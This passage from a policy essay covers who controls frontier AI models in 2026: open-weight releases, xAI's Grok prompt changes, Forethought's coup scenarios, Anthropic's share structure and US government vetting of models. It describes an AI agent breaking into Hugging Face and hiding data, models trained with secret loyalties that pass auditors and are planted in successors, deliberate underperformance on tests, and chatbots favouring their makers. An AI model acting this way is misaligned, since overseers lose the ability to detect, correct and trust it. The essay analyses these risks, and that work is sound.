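The NCSC also noted that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no abilities they couldn't already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations that had neglected basic precautions had less time before attackers took advantage.

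These attacks are a poor argument for guarding weights more closely, because stricter storage at Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't have affected someone who downloaded an open model or bought access from a reseller. Better checks on customers would have hindered the resellers. But no company can now withdraw the open models, because their developers released them to the public.

### The letter and the reply

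An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders are certain to get the model and the developer loses exclusive access to it, as happens to a lesser extent after a theft. RAND observed that once a model is public, there is no point in securing particular copies.

The dispute over open release intensified in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American models. American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and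 American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on strong models cheaply, create competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that a published model is "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them means a single failure can do widespread damage. If many people can examine a model, more of its faults should be found.

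Three days later Anthropic, which had not signed, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army and security services.

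Amodei's second fear is misuse. He thinks open-weight models may well be riskier here than closed ones, because guardrails are very hard to apply to them, their use is difficult to monitor, and they can't be withdrawn once released. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would achieve nothing, because the terrorists and criminals who might misuse them are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He would prefer to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

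Neither side wants a ban, and neither thinks a developer can control a model after publishing it, so they agree on more than the headlines implied. They disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers and whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

Commercial interest doesn't settle who is right. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, which all signed the letter, can make money when people need chips or data centres to run open ones. But OpenAI also signed, even though it sells closed models.

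### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The signatories can point to a case that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* recounts. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to decrypt material the agent had hidden on public services. A closed model might have worked as well, but its safeguards might have wrongly flagged the investigator as a hacker. Anthropic deals with that problem by giving selected defenders a version of its model without the hacking safeguards, but other defenders can't use that version.

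Software defenders have an important advantage because they can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. But the people who can use a strong model well are often not the people who get attacked. A small hospital, for example, may be as free as a criminal to download Kimi K3 but have nobody on its staff with time to run it. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker can let an agent try many actions and keep whatever works, but a defender who did that on a hospital's live systems might shut down its wards.

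The outlook for defenders looks worse in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. He presents this as a concern to test before release, not as an established fact. If he is right, attackers would have the advantage even if defenders had equal access to the model. The signatories mention only cybersecurity in their argument about defenders, so it shouldn't be extended to everything a model can do.

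### Does openness make models safer, or holders weaker?

Closed systems can fail without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's biological filters were off for its human-feedback vendors for almost a year, and no outsider could have known. Open release would help with some of these failures, because researchers could test a model without asking its maker.

Once a fault is found, however, a developer can fix it for everyone only if it controls every copy of the model. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models at hacking but helped with attacks without refusing. Moonshot could put better safeguards on its own service but not on copies that other people had downloaded, and anyone who disliked the new safeguards could keep the old version. When Anthropic discovered that its filters were off, it could switch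 them on again for everyone.

Open weights offer some protection against the holder. If a customer runs his own copy, the developer can't cut him off, read his requests or quietly replace the model with one that favours the developer's products. This improves integrity, but it doesn't protect against anything planted before release, which every copy would inherit, as users of DeepSeek R1 found.

Open release does less to spread the power that comes from the most advanced models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The gap has since narrowed on some tasks, but it is measured against models that the public can use, and Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger ones internally. A holder who wanted to abuse exclusive access would use one of those internal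 models, and wide public access to last year's model might not stop him. Open models limit how long an advantage lasts, so they help more against slow abuses than quick ones.

Amodei's position also has a gap. He warns about an authoritarian government with a lead in AI and about dangerous models that escape anyone's control, but not about abuse by an American company or the American government. Keeping America ahead does nothing to prevent such abuse. He acknowledges that his proposed tests would have to cover the whole world to be effective, which includes China. He thinks China might agree because it doesn't want AI used to make biological weapons either. That is plausible for biology but less so for hacking, since states routinely hack each other.

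Testing an open model is also harder than testing a closed one, because the tester has to consider what the model will do after strangers retrain it, as some certainly will. Whoever runs a compulsory test can hold back a model for good or bad reasons, so they are partly responsible for who gets powerful AI.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a middle course between open and closed release with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. Before publishing them, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't advance what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

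| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Keeping a model from learning a skill has an advantage over training it to refuse. A user who has the weights can train away a refusal and use the skill that remains, but can't unlock a skill the model never learned. The released version fails on 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the uncut version.

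Moonshot's new model is still very capable at hacking, even with hacking material cut from its training data. Without the cuts it scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts lowered its score by fewer than 10 points. Some of the remaining gain probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve and which filtering out hacking material would not remove. On a test of AI coding agents, the new model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A criminal group with enough computing power could also collect the missing material and train the model on it.

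Moonshot's restraint also could not bind anyone else. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model was better at hacking than the trimmed Kimi, so an attacker who could choose between the two lost 4.8 points because of Moonshot's decision, not the full 9.5. The cuts would have had more effect if every other developer had done the same, but each developer has a commercial reason to let somebody else go first.

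The model's size offers a little more protection. The new model builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Most people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which can screen requests and close accounts much as Anthropic can. But a well-funded gang could buy its own machines, and smaller models keep getting better.

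Maier praises Moonshot for describing openly how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. Now that the weights are public, other people can check the 81% score, but not the 90.5%, because Moonshot didn't publish the version that achieved it. Unless the company has deleted that version, it has a model that is better at writing exploits than the one it released, and outsiders can't see how the company uses it.

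## How lawful holders can abuse control and make it permanent

Moonshot has the legal right to keep a stronger version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for itself, but that is no evidence of how the company will use the model or whether anyone could stop the company from misusing it.

### Authority, accountability and trustworthiness

A holder has *legal authority* over an AI system if the law lets it decide what the system does and who may use it. It is *accountable* if somebody else can find out what it decided, ask why, and reverse the decision or punish the holder. It is *trustworthy* if it would use the system well even if nobody could do any of these things.

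People often treat authority as if it implied the other two, partly because of how security works. A login system can check that the chief executive's hardware key is genuine but not why she wants the weights, so it treats honest and corrupt requests the same way.

Over a long period, a corrupt government minister may be safer than a scrupulously honest sole owner of a private company who answers to almost nobody. The minister may do little harm because a legislature, the courts and the newspapers watch everything she signs. Outsiders can see whether those checks still exist, but they can only guess what the owner would do under pressure.

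The controls that secure an AI model can work just as well for whoever takes charge of it later. Suppose an honest, careful founder secures her company's best model so that no thief can copy the weights and the model follows instructions only from the person with the key. She uses it for three years to develop vaccines. Her investors could then fall out with her and install a new chief executive, who would get the key. Or her government could declare an emergency, order her to run the model for its security services and forbid her to tell anyone.

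The founder's own character can soon matter less than her successor's. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that she would ever abuse the model, a 5% chance each year that control passes to someone else, and a 20% chance that the new holder would abuse it. The chance of a handover within ten years is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the chance that the model ends up with a successor who would abuse it is about 8%. The 20% may be too low, since a model that nobody can steal or match is especially attractive to people who want power over others.

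Trusting the controls on a model therefore means trusting everyone who may later hold them, including people the founder has never met and governments not yet elected. She could instead design the controls so that using them requires approval from several people who don't answer to her or to each other. This would inconvenience her while she was in charge, but her successor couldn't abuse the model on his own.

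### What happened with Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. Nobody seriously disputes Musk's authority to decide how it answers. But he has promised users a "maximally truth-seeking AI", so they have reason to object if he or his staff secretly bias its answers.

Much of the story concerns Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changing them requires no retraining, so anyone with permission to edit the prompt can change Grok's answers to every user by rewriting a few lines of text.

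In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that the company had reversed it once people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point."

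Removing the instruction didn't clearly bring back the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about these controls.

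On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, such as a dog photo and a baseball player. Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt but didn't name the person who made it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, that person had bypassed the existing review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers round the clock.

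xAI changed the prompt again over the July 4 weekend, and this time it didn't call the change unauthorised. PolitiFact describes new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Antisemitic posts by Grok followed within days. In another case, Musk disliked Grok's answer that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation", and said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, which WBUR (2025) notes is in line with his own position.

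Also in July, xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a post on his software blog, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison of both sides.

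Willison found nothing in the prompt about consulting Musk and thought the searches were probably unintended. He guessed that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion. xAI gave a similar explanation and added an instruction to the prompt that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

xAI itself says that someone inside the company twice changed Grok's instructions, once to shield Musk and Trump from criticism and once to push a political claim. Several users saw the searches for themselves. The evidence doesn't show that Musk ordered the February or May changes, or that xAI trained Grok 4 to defer to him. But before Grok's answer on Western civilization changed, Musk said he would change it.

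The New York Times tried to measure how Grok's political answers had shifted overall. Reporters asked it 41 political questions, using system prompts from different periods to recreate older versions, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues.

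Models from other companies have shown subtler favouritism. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 question templates. They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers, but no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, which is a larger bias than it may seem, because a model scoring near 1 would be too biased to use.

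In one test, Grok 4.3 had to say how a user should treat xAI in light of a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's views. It answered, "No changes needed", because xAI had fixed the problem. Finke and Casper chose this example as an unusually favourable one. Nobody could detect the average tilt from a handful of conversations. The experiment also can't show whether the companies caused the tilt deliberately or by accident, or whether the models developed it in some other way.

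xAI's remedies don't all restrain the same people. Making employees get a review before they change the prompt protects Musk from his staff, but it doesn't protect users from Musk. Publishing the prompts restrains him too, because anyone can compare one version with the next. It doesn't reveal changes made through training, however, and an owner who wanted to hide something would presumably make it there.

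### Replacing the people who might refuse

Tilting a chatbot is a small abuse compared with those in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning.

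Even dictators rely on soldiers to fire their weapons and officials to process orders, and any of these people may refuse, resign or tell someone. A leader could avoid this problem with an AI workforce that openly obeys only him. Forethought calls this *singular loyalty*.

Such a workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity, so the system will carry out instructions that are wrong but legal. In another, a head of state asks for military robots that obey him as commander-in-chief, and the army is in too much of a hurry to decide whether the robots should put his orders or the law first.

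A *secret loyalty* could spread even where people would reject an openly loyal system. The process might go like this:

1. A chief executive replaces her human researchers with AI systems that do what she tells them.
2. She orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to her, while ensuring that it passes its safety tests.
3. That model helps build its successor and plants the same loyalty in it, and the successor does the same in turn.
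4. The army adopts weapons that one of these later models designed or controls. Its inspectors test them carefully, but the tampering took place several generations earlier, inside the company.
5. She gives the order, and the weapons obey her.

The chief executive's power would no longer depend on her job. If the board dismissed her after step 3, the company's models would still work for her.

In 2025 Forethought judged that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult technically. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train basic versions into open-weight models and get them past auditors who can only question the model from outside. Hiding one in a big company's main product is much harder, and there it would also have to survive any later training. The idea that models would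 pass secret loyalties from one generation to the next is still a prediction.

Exclusive access to AI could be enough for a coup even without loyal machines in the army. Forethought expects fewer organisations to have the best models as training costs rise and AI research speeds up for whoever is ahead, and also if governments merge projects. It also expects fewer people inside each organisation to have access, because researchers now need the strongest models for their work, but a company may not need those researchers once AI does the research.

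A small group with sole access to an AI with superhuman hacking skills could take over military machines that others built. It wouldn't necessarily need all of them, since plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening. A president with sole access to an AI with superhuman strategic skills could win elections, find legal loopholes and dismantle the checks on his power without using force.

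Each kind of control makes the others easier to get. Openly loyal AI researchers can plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best research model leaves everyone else without the tools to find them. A secretly loyal model can also work properly for its master but deliberately do badly on tests, so outsiders may never learn how capable it is.

### When security is the excuse

As models become more dangerous, Forethought expects companies to withhold the most powerful capabilities from their own staff. It fears that chief executives will demand unrestricted, unmonitored access for themselves, saying that this makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could demand the same access on national security grounds.

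A few people could gain unchecked control of a model through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose 2,000 employees of a company can use its best internal model without guardrails. After an attempted theft, the head of security cuts that number to 150. The next model is much better at hacking, so she cuts it to 12 and also limits who can read the logs, because they contain working attacks. The chief executive and two deputies are among the 12, and they persuade her not to log their requests because their work is confidential. She can point to a real threat each time. By the end, three people can do what they like with the model, and nobody else can find out.

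The executives' exemption is also bad security. A spy who broke into the chief executive's account could use the company's most dangerous model without leaving a record, so keeping a record matters most for her account. Cutting the number of users from 2,000 to 150 may well be worthwhile. But exempting the people at the top makes abuse more likely and does nothing to keep thieves out, so one simple test of a security measure is whether it applies to the people who ordered it.

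Secrecy about a whole project is riskier still. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would give a few insiders far too much power and leave them to judge whether the AI was safe without help from most of the world's experts. He used to worry that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret project even if the American public doesn't, just as the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the public but not from the Soviet Union.

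Kokotajlo's reply about racing depends on rivals already moving at nearly full speed, which may not be true. But Fudenberg and Koh's model supports him for a different reason, which is that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. His argument also doesn't require a company to publish its weights or training methods.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes how a company might conceal such a project without lying. It could use its best systems to speed up its own research and get far ahead, while outsiders kept judging it by its public products. The public did learn of the stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, through a risk report and employees who talked to a journalist.

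### Nobody, one actor, several or everyone

Forethought compares how access to a dangerous capability affects the risk of a coup and the risk of *proliferation*, the spread of that capability to terrorists and hostile states.

| Who has the capability | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low, if the guardrails hold | Low, if the guardrails hold |
| One actor | Very high | Low, if security is good |
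| Several trusted actors | Lower, because they can watch and match each other | Higher, because there are more places to steal it from |
| Everyone | Lower still, because nobody has exclusive access | Highest |

A rule that gives nobody access to a capability can leave one actor with it, without anyone noticing. Suppose a company trains its only powerful model to refuse all help with designing weapons. If the chief executive can have the refusals removed, she is the only person in the world with that capability. Forethought therefore says that if nobody is supposed to have access, it is essential that nobody can bypass the guardrails.

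Sharing control among several bodies doesn't require many of them. In another invented example, a single holder has a 15% chance of abusing a capability, and each body with access adds an independent 1% chance that the capability escapes and an outsider misuses it. Sharing it among three bodies that watch each other cuts the chance of abuse to 4%, while the chance of misuse by an outsider rises from 1% to about 3%. Adding seven more bodies cuts the chance of abuse only to 3%, but raises the chance of misuse by an outsider to almost 10%. If the two harms are equally bad, three bodies are much better than one and also better than ten.

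How many people should have access depends on the capability. Forethought would give the public access to strategic advice in most cases, because it is useful to everyone and does little damage when widely shared. It would offer hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and have several parties monitor how they use them. It would give military capabilities to few people, but have more than one government body oversee them. It would let employees and auditors use the best AI research models, so that executives couldn't give AI systems hidden loyalties too sophisticated for anyone else to detect.

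### Reasons to doubt the danger

Rival companies can check each other. If four of them have equally strong models, none can easily overpower the rest, and an auditor can use one company's model to inspect another's, since the same executive is unlikely to have tampered with both. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead. Rivals are also willing to embarrass each other, as when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly mocked xAI over the "white genocide" replies.

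But Altman was reacting to something every user of X could see, and competitors can't inspect a model they don't know about. A lead of several months might also be decisive if AI was greatly speeding up research by then.

Staff would probably notice an attempt to plant a secret loyalty today. The chief executive would need engineers to prepare the training data and run the job, and any of them might talk. This is a strong reason to think the danger is not immediate, but it weakens as companies hand more of this work to AI. Review by colleagues can fail even now. Users drew attention to Grok's February instruction, and the person behind the May change got past xAI's reviewers.

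A coup also takes many abilities, and AI may not acquire them all at once. A company with an excellent hacking model might paralyse an army but not replace it, and the government would have time to respond. Forethought replies that automated AI research could bring many capabilities at about the same time. That is plausible for software, but factories and robots take longer to build, so the secret private army is one of Forethought's less convincing scenarios.

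The objection applies less to people who already run a government. A president already has police and tax inspectors, so he doesn't need robot soldiers. AI could help him watch his opponents, enforce laws selectively against them and replace officials who won't cooperate, and he could start before AI was good at everything else. Smaller abuses need even less, since a few lines of text were enough to change Grok's answers.

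Spreading capabilities across competing projects also has dangers, since they may take more risks than a single project would. Forethought concedes that a single national project could reduce racing, invest more in safety and guard its weights better. It advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does centralise, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and companies to share in running it or selling access.

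A leader determined to seize power might abolish such safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but points out that many would-be dictators are opportunists. Someone who would use a secretly loyal army if he already had one might not be willing to spend years fighting his board, the legislature and the courts to get one.

### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is a test of whether founder control protects a company's mission or removes a check on its leaders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing. The shares open to public buyers carry at most 49.9% of the vote in total. A single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide. The five-seat Long-Term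 Benefit Trust holds another special share and uses it to elect a majority of the board.

The supervoting power is meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors couldn't vote the founders out for holding back a profitable model because it was dangerous, or for abusing it. Investors used to have more leverage. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of them had a kill switch in the trust arrangement.

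Shareholders were probably never much of a check on the abuses described here. They see a company's accounts but not its logs of who used which model, and they might not mind an abuse that made money. The trust matters more because its trustees elect directors, and boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives. The trustees could presumably remove a chief executive this way even if the founders objected. In October the four serving trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. But even people of that standing can act only on what they know, and much of their information will come from the managers they are supposed to check.

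The structure handles succession better than the perfect lock. The founders' voting share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company, so a later chief executive can't simply inherit it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders.

Until the founders' controlling vote disappears, though, fewer and fewer people may control it. Four founders make a majority now. If only three were left and a majority of them still decided, two people would control 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic equity, and could keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%. Owning less of the company should make the founders less tempted to put profit ahead of safety, but they would also lose less money if they ran it badly.

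On balance, the founders' 50.1% share seems more likely to protect the mission than to free them to abuse their models, as long as the trust stays independent and well informed. But it doesn't protect against state coercion, because it wouldn't let the founders refuse if a government could lawfully order Anthropic to hand over a model.

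## Government control over who may use the strongest models

A government can control an AI model without seizing it, by letting the company run the model and deciding who else may use it. The US government began to do roughly this with the strongest American models in 2026. This moved the decision from a few executives to officials who answer, at least in principle, to voters and courts. But officials made much of the new policy in secret, which weakens the accountability that should make a government a better holder than a company.

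### From Glasswing to the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected partners, who could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak. Each company chose its own partners, and a hospital chain that Anthropic left out had no obvious way to make the company explain or reconsider its decision.

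On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. It also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly didn't authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

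Ten days later the government used compulsion anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access to both models stopped worldwide. These details come from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing the government. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the directive as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreigners in ninety minutes.

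The legal basis was weak. Officials seem to have relied on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit, partly because the bureau had said that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. A listed export category for model weights might have given the government a firmer basis, but in May 2025 the administration had scrapped the rule that created one. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. A week later the government lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days. Courts rarely settle a new legal question that quickly, so they may do little to restrain an official who needs only a few weeks of control.

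On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for a directive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), a briefing by the risk-analysis firm RANE, quotes the company as not wanting such a process to become "the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

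CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was also choosing who could join Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation "voluntary" (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*), but CNBC's sources disagreed.

Some evidence on this point emerged in October, when the government had to list the records it was withholding from Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of that list, describes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identified partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore clearing individual customers, and they started more than a month before they finished the framework. The list doesn't show whether a company could have refused, but each had seen the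 government use force against Anthropic on 12 June, which would have made its requests hard to turn down.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by 1 August, within the order's 60-day deadline. It is seven pages long, and the White House has not published it.

Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people briefed on White House meetings, whose accounts Protect Democracy collected in its filing. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define "closed" or "advanced". It exempts open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Officials from several parts of the administration would review a covered model for 30 days in a high-security environment that logged every use. During that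 time, the company's own employees would have restricted access to the model.

If those reports are right, the restriction on employees would protect the public from the company for a month, since executives couldn't easily use the new model for their own purposes. But it would also give government officials nearly exclusive access to the strongest model in the country, and the engineers who knew it best might be unable to see what the officials did with it. Logs would restrain the officials only if somebody outside their group could read them.

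On 4 August, a selected group of technology companies previewed the framework at the White House. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller firms and open-source developers mostly weren't invited. In September, more than 25 organisations from both left and right asked the White House to publish the document, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare.

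Protect Democracy requested records on the government's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government first released 132 pages, almost all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides then reached an agreement, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). The Information also reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. One of the withheld records, a draft of the executive order, is the one the government cites as covering its legal authority for the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

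Those reasons don't fit well with what an unnamed White House official said in August, that being unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" something "to everyone". In October the government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The executive order calls for a classified test but doesn't require the framework to be classified. The seven pages may contain something dangerous, but the government had already shown them to a group of technology companies.

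### What a government can do that a company can't

The administration defends the order in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences, protect critical infrastructure and keep America ahead in AI. Anthropic's managers may share these public purposes, but unlike Trump, they were not elected.

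Officials also know things that companies don't. Suppose Anthropic wants to give Mythos to a power company whose network a foreign intelligence service has broken into. The NSA may know about the break-in, and Anthropic almost certainly doesn't. If officials can veto the partner, they can prevent a theft. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress (2026), adds that early review could help agencies find vulnerabilities and ways the model could be abused before its release.

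Speed is another advantage. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress didn't pass its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, until July 2010, after unemployment had peaked. A legislature that took two years to respond to a model that could shut down power grids would probably be too late, so somebody has to be able to act sooner.

Some of the administration's critics accept this. Conner concedes that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, thinks voluntary reports from AI companies are not enough and wants "well-defined government response capabilities" in place before the next major incident.

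People can also force a government to explain itself in ways that don't work on a company. Protect Democracy hasn't obtained the framework, but it made the government list every record it was withholding and give a legal reason for each. That is how the public learned of the 28 messages about cleared partners. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Anthropic, so nobody could have used it to find out how the company picked its Glasswing partners in April.

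### Discretion without published rules

A public mandate is worth less when the public can't find out how officials use it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that opposes regulating AI but shapes the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had hired none of the experts they needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". If he is right about the experts, the government's advantage in knowledge is smaller than it looks, because officials can know which foreign spies are active without knowing how dangerous a new model is.

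Unpublished rules favour companies that are already large, even if no one acts corruptly. A company that has read the framework can plan a release around it, while a start-up that hasn't must guess whether the rules will cover its next model and how long a review might delay it. Large companies can also afford staff in Washington to ask officials about the rules.

Corruption would be hard to detect, however. Conner imagines officials secretly deciding that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee isn't, which would give one party better AI before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival his family had invested in. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that under the present system either could happen without the public knowing.

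The government could also use its approval as leverage over models' answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials could withhold approval of a model until its maker explained why it disagreed with federal policy. Londono's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, makes a related complaint, calling the supposedly voluntary programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". So dislike of Trump can't explain all the criticism, although it may explain some of Conner's.

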